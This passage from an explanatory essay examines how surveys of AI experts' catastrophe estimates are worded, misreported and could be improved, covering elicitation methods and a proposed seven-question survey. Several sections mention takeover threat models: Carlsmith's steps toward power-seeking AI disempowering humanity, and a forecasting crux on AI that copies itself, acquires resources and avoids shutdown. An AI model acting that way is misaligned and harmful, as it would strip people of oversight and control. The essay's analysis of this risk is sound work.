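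Holt's answer would be just as sensible if only a tenth of the engineers were worried. If ten in a hundred said 10% and the rest said zero, the average would be 1%, and still nobody would board. The comparison correctly shows that the risk of an unlikely outcome can be intolerable. People who hear that experts consider extinction improbable may need that reminder.

Comparing the survey result to engineers giving a plane a 10% chance of crashing misrepresents where the number comes from. Such engineers have presumably tested the plane's parts, and they can consult a century of aviation records. The ESPAI respondents had published machine-learning papers, but most were not building the systems in question, and no superintelligence existed for them to inspect. They were more like aerodynamics researchers asked about an aircraft that nobody has designed. Their worry would be a good reason to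 examine any proposed design closely, but it wouldn't be based on tests of the aircraft.

Axios proposed a version in September 2026 that avoids part of this problem. In it, Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. This is closer to what Hubinger said because it concerns a future product. A passenger could reasonably stay on the current plane and demand to know why Boeing was building the next one.

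### What 94% of Australians want

A University of Queensland survey used the comparison with aviation to ask only how much risk people would tolerate. Of the 933 Australians surveyed, 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation (*New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). "Expected" here presumably means "demanded". This is a better use of the comparison, because people can say how much risk they will accept without knowing anything about AI.

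But it is easy to demand safety when nobody mentions the trade-offs. Some respondents may also have been thinking of self-driving cars or medical software rather than extinction, and aviation is an obvious model for those technologies.

The announcement puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and says that AI experts consider the risk from AI 30,000 times higher. Such ratios depend heavily on whether the comparison is with one flight or many. A 10% risk over a decade is 3 million times the risk of a single flight, but only 15,000 times the risk of taking twenty flights a year for that decade.

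Almost any estimate of extinction risk is too high to meet the aviation standard. Even a risk of 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit, would be 3,000 times that of a flight. The 94% figure therefore can't show whether Australians agree with Hubinger or with LeCun, because someone who fully trusted LeCun could still want AI to be safer.

### A median mistaken for a headcount

Other retellings make experts sound less worried than they are. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading a median of 5% as 5% of researchers expecting an extremely bad outcome. The median means that at least half of the researchers gave 5% or more. The misreading makes a concern that is common in the field look like a fringe belief. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release made the same kind of mistake with its 33% figure.

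A median can't show how many researchers expect extinction, meaning they think it more likely than not. If all 100 researchers in a survey say 5%, the median is 5% and none of them expect extinction. If 51 say 5% and the other 49 say 90%, the median is still 5%, but nearly half expect extinction.

Journalists have confused the median with the mean. IFLScience reported that the "mean prediction" in the 2023 survey was 5%, but that was the median, and the mean was 16.2%. IT Brew (2024) wrote that experts "only offered an average estimate of 5%". "Average" can refer to a median, but many readers will assume it refers to the mean, which was more than three times as high.

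In the survey, 48% of the researchers who were optimistic overall still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, but Gizmodo described that chance only as "non-zero". Scientific American correctly reported the main result, that half of respondents gave such outcomes a chance of 5% or more, in an article highly critical of the survey.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

In the Harvard study, the audience heard an argument for the danger, not just a number. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

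Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event, and one of them was the speaker whose effect they were measuring. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people completed both surveys. The mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, calculated from the midpoints of the answer bins, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up a full 20-point bin, from 40–60% to 60–80%, even though most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer. Another 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

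People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The pattern in the other rows is what we would expect if newcomers started with only a loose estimate. It also fits the XPT, where months of argument barely changed the minds of people who mostly had firm views. But XPT participants argued with opponents, whereas the Harvard audience mainly heard from one side.

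Before the event, 93% of attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This shows little about the public, because attendees had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title. Only 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

The added assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" can't explain the shift, because the wording was the same both times. A desire to agree with the speaker might explain some of it, even though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, and they didn't check whether the shift lasted.

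### Experiments on audiences

In three experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different headlines about AI. Those about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

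That is evidence against a common complaint about the September warnings. Shendruk calls extinction a distraction from harm that AI is already doing, and Albergotti (2026) argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss economic and social risks. The experiments suggest that most people can worry about both. They don't rule out distraction in parliaments, which have limited time for new laws, or in newspapers, which have limited front-page space.

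Some advocates have the opposite concern, that talk of extinction won't move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with information unconnected to their own lives. Coxon's 100 million views suggest that people don't always avoid the subject, though a view shows only that the post appeared on a screen.

None of these studies tested how people interpret a particular probability from an expert, and no published experiment on P(doom) appears to have done so. Research on more ordinary risks suggests that the wording would matter. In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient, but only 21% refused when told that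 similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The first wording may make people picture twenty violent patients, much as the aeroplane makes them picture a crash.

People can also misunderstand a probability they hear every day. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Most people in New York chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In the four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day. Meteorologists can explain their number by pointing to past days with similar weather. Hubinger has no similar decades to point to, so he can only explain his 10% as a measure of his confidence.

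## How can the question be put better?

Long before anyone surveyed AI researchers, nuclear engineers needed probabilities for reactor accidents that had never happened, and had to rely on experts' judgment. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first documented how it collected such judgments, in 1975, it found large differences between the experts and no obvious way to decide whom to believe. Researchers have since developed careful procedures for questioning experts, called *structured expert elicitation*.

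### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The *classical model*, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988, gives more weight to experts who know the limits of their knowledge. As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, each expert answers target questions, which matter for the decision, and calibration questions from the same field. The researchers know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

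Someone who gives ten such ranges should expect about one to miss. An expert with well-judged ranges has a 7% chance of missing at least three through bad luck, and a 0.2% chance of missing at least five. The expert's accuracy score is a probability of this kind. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can avoid missing by making every range very wide. The researchers multiply the two scores, exclude experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off, and use the results to weight the remaining experts' answers.

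In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions on topics such as the weight of the commercial fish catch. All nine had strong credentials, but only two experts' judgments counted in the combined estimate. Across 33 studies, only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 5%. Colson and Cooke cite research in which experts' ratings of each other matched experience and publications but not performance, so asking colleagues whom to trust doesn't solve the problem.

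The weighted average had a better combined score than a simple average in 31 of the 33 studies. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke's earlier comparisons favoured the method by using the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Colson and Cooke report a fairer test, which set the weights with some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted average still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Ten calibration questions, the usual number, may also be too few to rank individuals. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

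The classical model could work well for next year's benchmark scores or chip sales. It is much harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable events to base calibration questions on. Researchers could substitute short-run questions about AI, but in the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-run risk. Reciprocal scoring only replaces the missing answers with other people's forecasts.

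Weighting experts by how well they answer unrelated questions could badly distort a panel's estimate. Suppose half of a panel puts the risk at 20% and half at 0.1%, and only two experts pass the cut-off, as happened in the Great Lakes study. If those two are weighted equally, the panel's estimate would be 20%, about 10% or 0.1%, depending on which two happened to be good at forecasting benchmarks.

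Colson and Cooke consider expert judgment well suited to questions such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in principle and can compare with measurements in other organisms. They warn that when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, nobody may have the expertise to predict it. The risk from AI depends on what companies and governments do, as Russell told Bartlett.

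### Answer, discuss, answer again

The Sheffield framework, which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, relies on discussion instead of scores. A facilitator gives everyone a summary of the evidence. Each expert then privately states a plausible range for the unknown quantity, then a median and quartiles. The facilitator shows the group the resulting probability curves, and the experts explain why their curves differ. Finally, they agree on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

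There is much less evidence that this improves accuracy, because experts in the framework aren't tested on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke also warn that methods based on group interaction can fail to overcome bad group dynamics, such as deference to a senior colleague. On AI risk, the experts would have to agree on how far an impartial observer should trust worried and sceptical experts, and much of their existing disagreement is about that.

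The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") has participants discuss a question but doesn't require them to agree. They first research the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. They then see each other's anonymous answers, discuss them, and privately answer again. The organisers average the second answers.

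*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 questions about the near future of the Great Barrier Reef. The study randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and compared their answers with measurements taken later. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and discussion improved the answers further. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the protocol also performed well against prediction markets in early studies.

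Part of the benefit came from clearing up misunderstandings. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count in a two-minute survey of a reef. During the discussion, one participant said their answer of 60 had been a mistake and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies collecting the data had checked them. Experts could also misread a question about AI catastrophe, so they need to discuss what it means before their answers are used as evidence.

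This part of the protocol is quite easy to apply to AI risk. Experts could also give a range, such as "probably 10%, but anywhere from 1% to 30% seems reasonable", which would help distinguish a firm 10% from a guess. Hemming and colleagues could check whether ranges were too narrow by waiting a few months, but nobody can do that for AI risk. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

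### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 "concerned" experts and 11 sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

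They estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change wasn't all due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

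The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The one that would bring the sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, though it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

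This is good evidence that both sides have settled beliefs. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, so they weren't just misunderstanding each other. They started from different pictures of the world, with the sceptics assuming that it usually changes slowly and the concerned group thinking of how many large animals died out after humans arrived. Scholars in other fields don't readily change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated.

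The two sides were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population or very low wellbeing. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A deadline of 2100 therefore makes a disagreement about timing look like one about whether AI is dangerous.

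The agreement may be partly due to the format, since people tend to give a higher total probability when several disasters are described separately. But the agreement fits what the sceptics wrote. One thought the policies should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger project that asked about many kinds of harm at once. It used the Delphi method, which is related to the IDEA protocol but older. Experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The team, from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

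For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming no new efforts to reduce the risk and then assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Without new efforts, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With new efforts, the number fell to five, but all 24 risks were still above 5%.

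| Source of the catastrophe | No new efforts | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are high partly because the threshold is low. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. A million deaths falls in the same category but, at the $10 million per life mentioned earlier, would be a hundred times worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. So an expert who gives 20% could be thinking of an expensive wave of cybercrime or of a pandemic.

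The answer format may have raised the figures further. When people divide probability among five levels, partition dependence pulls their answers towards 20% each, which is close to the highest averages in the study. Repeated rounds don't remove that pull if everyone uses the same five levels. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves.

Combining the 24 estimates creates another problem. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the risks overlap heavily, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) more cautiously gave the chance of a catastrophe as at least 10%. That is a fair minimum, but its list of possible outcomes begins with more than one million deaths, and readers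 may overlook that any of the other outcomes would also count.

The experts' written reasons helped identify bad questions. The survey included risks to the welfare of AI systems themselves, but the harm scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment. The comments showed, as the ratings alone could not, that experts had interpreted the question in different ways. Saeri and colleagues therefore left those ratings out of their main charts and warned against reading them as evidence that the issue is unimportant.

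### Breaking the probability into steps

Experts can also show how they arrived at a number. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically in the world | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
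| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Separating the steps makes it much easier to argue with him. Someone else might also reach 5% by being nearly certain that people will build such systems but confident that people can make them safe. That person would agree with Carlsmith's total but disagree with him about which research is most useful.

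The main objection is that multiplying many probabilities can produce an answer that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, and the small errors compound. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but someone who gives each step 80% gets 26%.

People also find it hard to assume that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that each of two steps towards disaster has a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Each step has an overall chance of 50%, but the chance of both is 34%, because if the first step happens, the world is probably careless, which makes the second more likely. A respondent who overlooks this multiplies 50% by 50% and gets 25%.

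A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument,

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a sceptic multiplies the probabilities of several steps and gets a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it is. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, almost entirely because the argument might be wrong. Allowing for a flawed argument matters much less for an estimate like Carlsmith's. If his argument had a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk were 10% in that case, the total would rise only from 5% to 6%.

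The bias can also go the other way. An expert who lists six things that must go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80% chance, will conclude that disaster has a 74% chance. A survey could ask half its respondents for the steps to disaster and the other half for the steps to safety. If the two halves' estimates disagreed badly, neither would be a good measure of what the experts believe.

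### The stop button in seven questions

Interviewers can improve on a stop-button question in less than eight weeks by replacing it with a short series of questions, each with "don't know" as an option. The answers below come from an invented researcher called Nadia.

| | Question | Nadia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose every government bans the training of AI more capable than today's for ten years. Inspectors monitor all large data centres, and nobody cheats. Would you support this? | Yes |
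| 2 | What is your main reason? | "Nobody has the right to take this risk with everyone's lives." |
| 3 | What is the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 without the ban? | 4% |
| 4 | And with the ban? | 2% |
| 5 | Suppose the ban would halve the risk, whatever the risk was. Below what risk without the ban would you oppose it? | About 1% |
| 6 | If the good that AI could do counts as 1, how bad is extinction, and how bad is a ten-year delay? | 20 and 0.1 |
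| 7 | Please give your answer to question 3 again as "1 in X". | 1 in 50 |

Nadia thinks there is a 96% chance that AI won't cause a catastrophe. She supports the ban because she considers extinction 20 times as bad as success would be good, and a ten-year delay a fairly small loss. Someone who heard only the first answer might wrongly assume that she expects a catastrophe.

Her answers are consistent. By the rule for pauses given earlier, the ban is worth the reduction in risk times the total at stake, or 0.02 × 21 = 0.42, which is more than the 0.1 that would be lost. By the same rule, she should change her mind at 0.95%, close to the 1% she gave. If she had said 20%, the researchers would know that something else mattered to her, perhaps a dislike of inspectors, and could look for it in her stated reason.

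The series also shows that her support for the ban depends more on her values than on the exact size of her P(doom). If new research halved her estimate of the risk to 2%, and the ban would still halve that risk, she would keep supporting it. If she still put the risk at 4% but came to think extinction only twice as bad as success would be good, the ban would be worth 0.06 and she should oppose it.

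Asking for the probability twice checks the format. Nadia's second answer, 2%, is half her first, but both are above the 1% at which she would change her mind. If her second answer had been 1 in 10,000, the researchers should report that she supports the ban but has no stable estimate of the risk. "Don't know" can also be informative, because someone who can't choose between 2% and 40% might skip question 3 and still be sure that the risk is above their own limit.

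The question asks for respondents' reason before their probabilities, so that the probabilities don't suggest the reason. Researchers could also ask a random half of the respondents about a ban that covers only American companies. A large difference in support between the two halves would show that support depends heavily on who has to stop.

Some experts would rather not state a limit as a probability. *'AI Emergency Eject Criteria' Survey*, a forum post, asks what a hypothetical AI system would have to demonstrate before researchers would agree to halt AI development completely. Answers of this kind are easier to check later, because a system either meets the stated criterion or doesn't. One reader worried that people unfamiliar with the arguments would find the survey confusing, and another worried that only people who knew the subject well would respond.

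No series of questions can ensure that people answer honestly. Someone who badly wants the ban can exaggerate in every answer, and someone who has never thought about extinction can make up all six numbers. Question 6 is also hard to answer. Some people will say that extinction is infinitely bad, which would commit them to supporting any ban that reduced the risk at all, so an interviewer should ask whether they really mean that.

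### What the longer version costs

Seven questions would displace seven other topics, and a survey like ESPAI has little room for that. Demanding methods also lead some participants to drop out. In the reef study, 101 people agreed to take part, 76 completed the first round and 58 completed the second. In the Queensland and MIT study, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

Drop-out can distort the results as well as shrink the sample. Suppose 100 experts start the series, evenly divided on the ban. If 10% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents lose patience and quit, 45 supporters and 30 opponents remain, and measured support rises from 50% to 60%. Researchers can limit this distortion by asking the first question at the start and recording the answers of people who leave.

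The results are also harder to quote. A headline has room for "Most AI researchers would stop AI" but not for "Most would support a ten-year worldwide ban with inspections, though half of those put the risk of extinction below 5%", and an editor will probably cut the second half. A podcast host has no time for seven questions but could still ask three: what the button does, how likely the guest thinks a catastrophe is, and how low that likelihood would have to be for the guest not to press the button.
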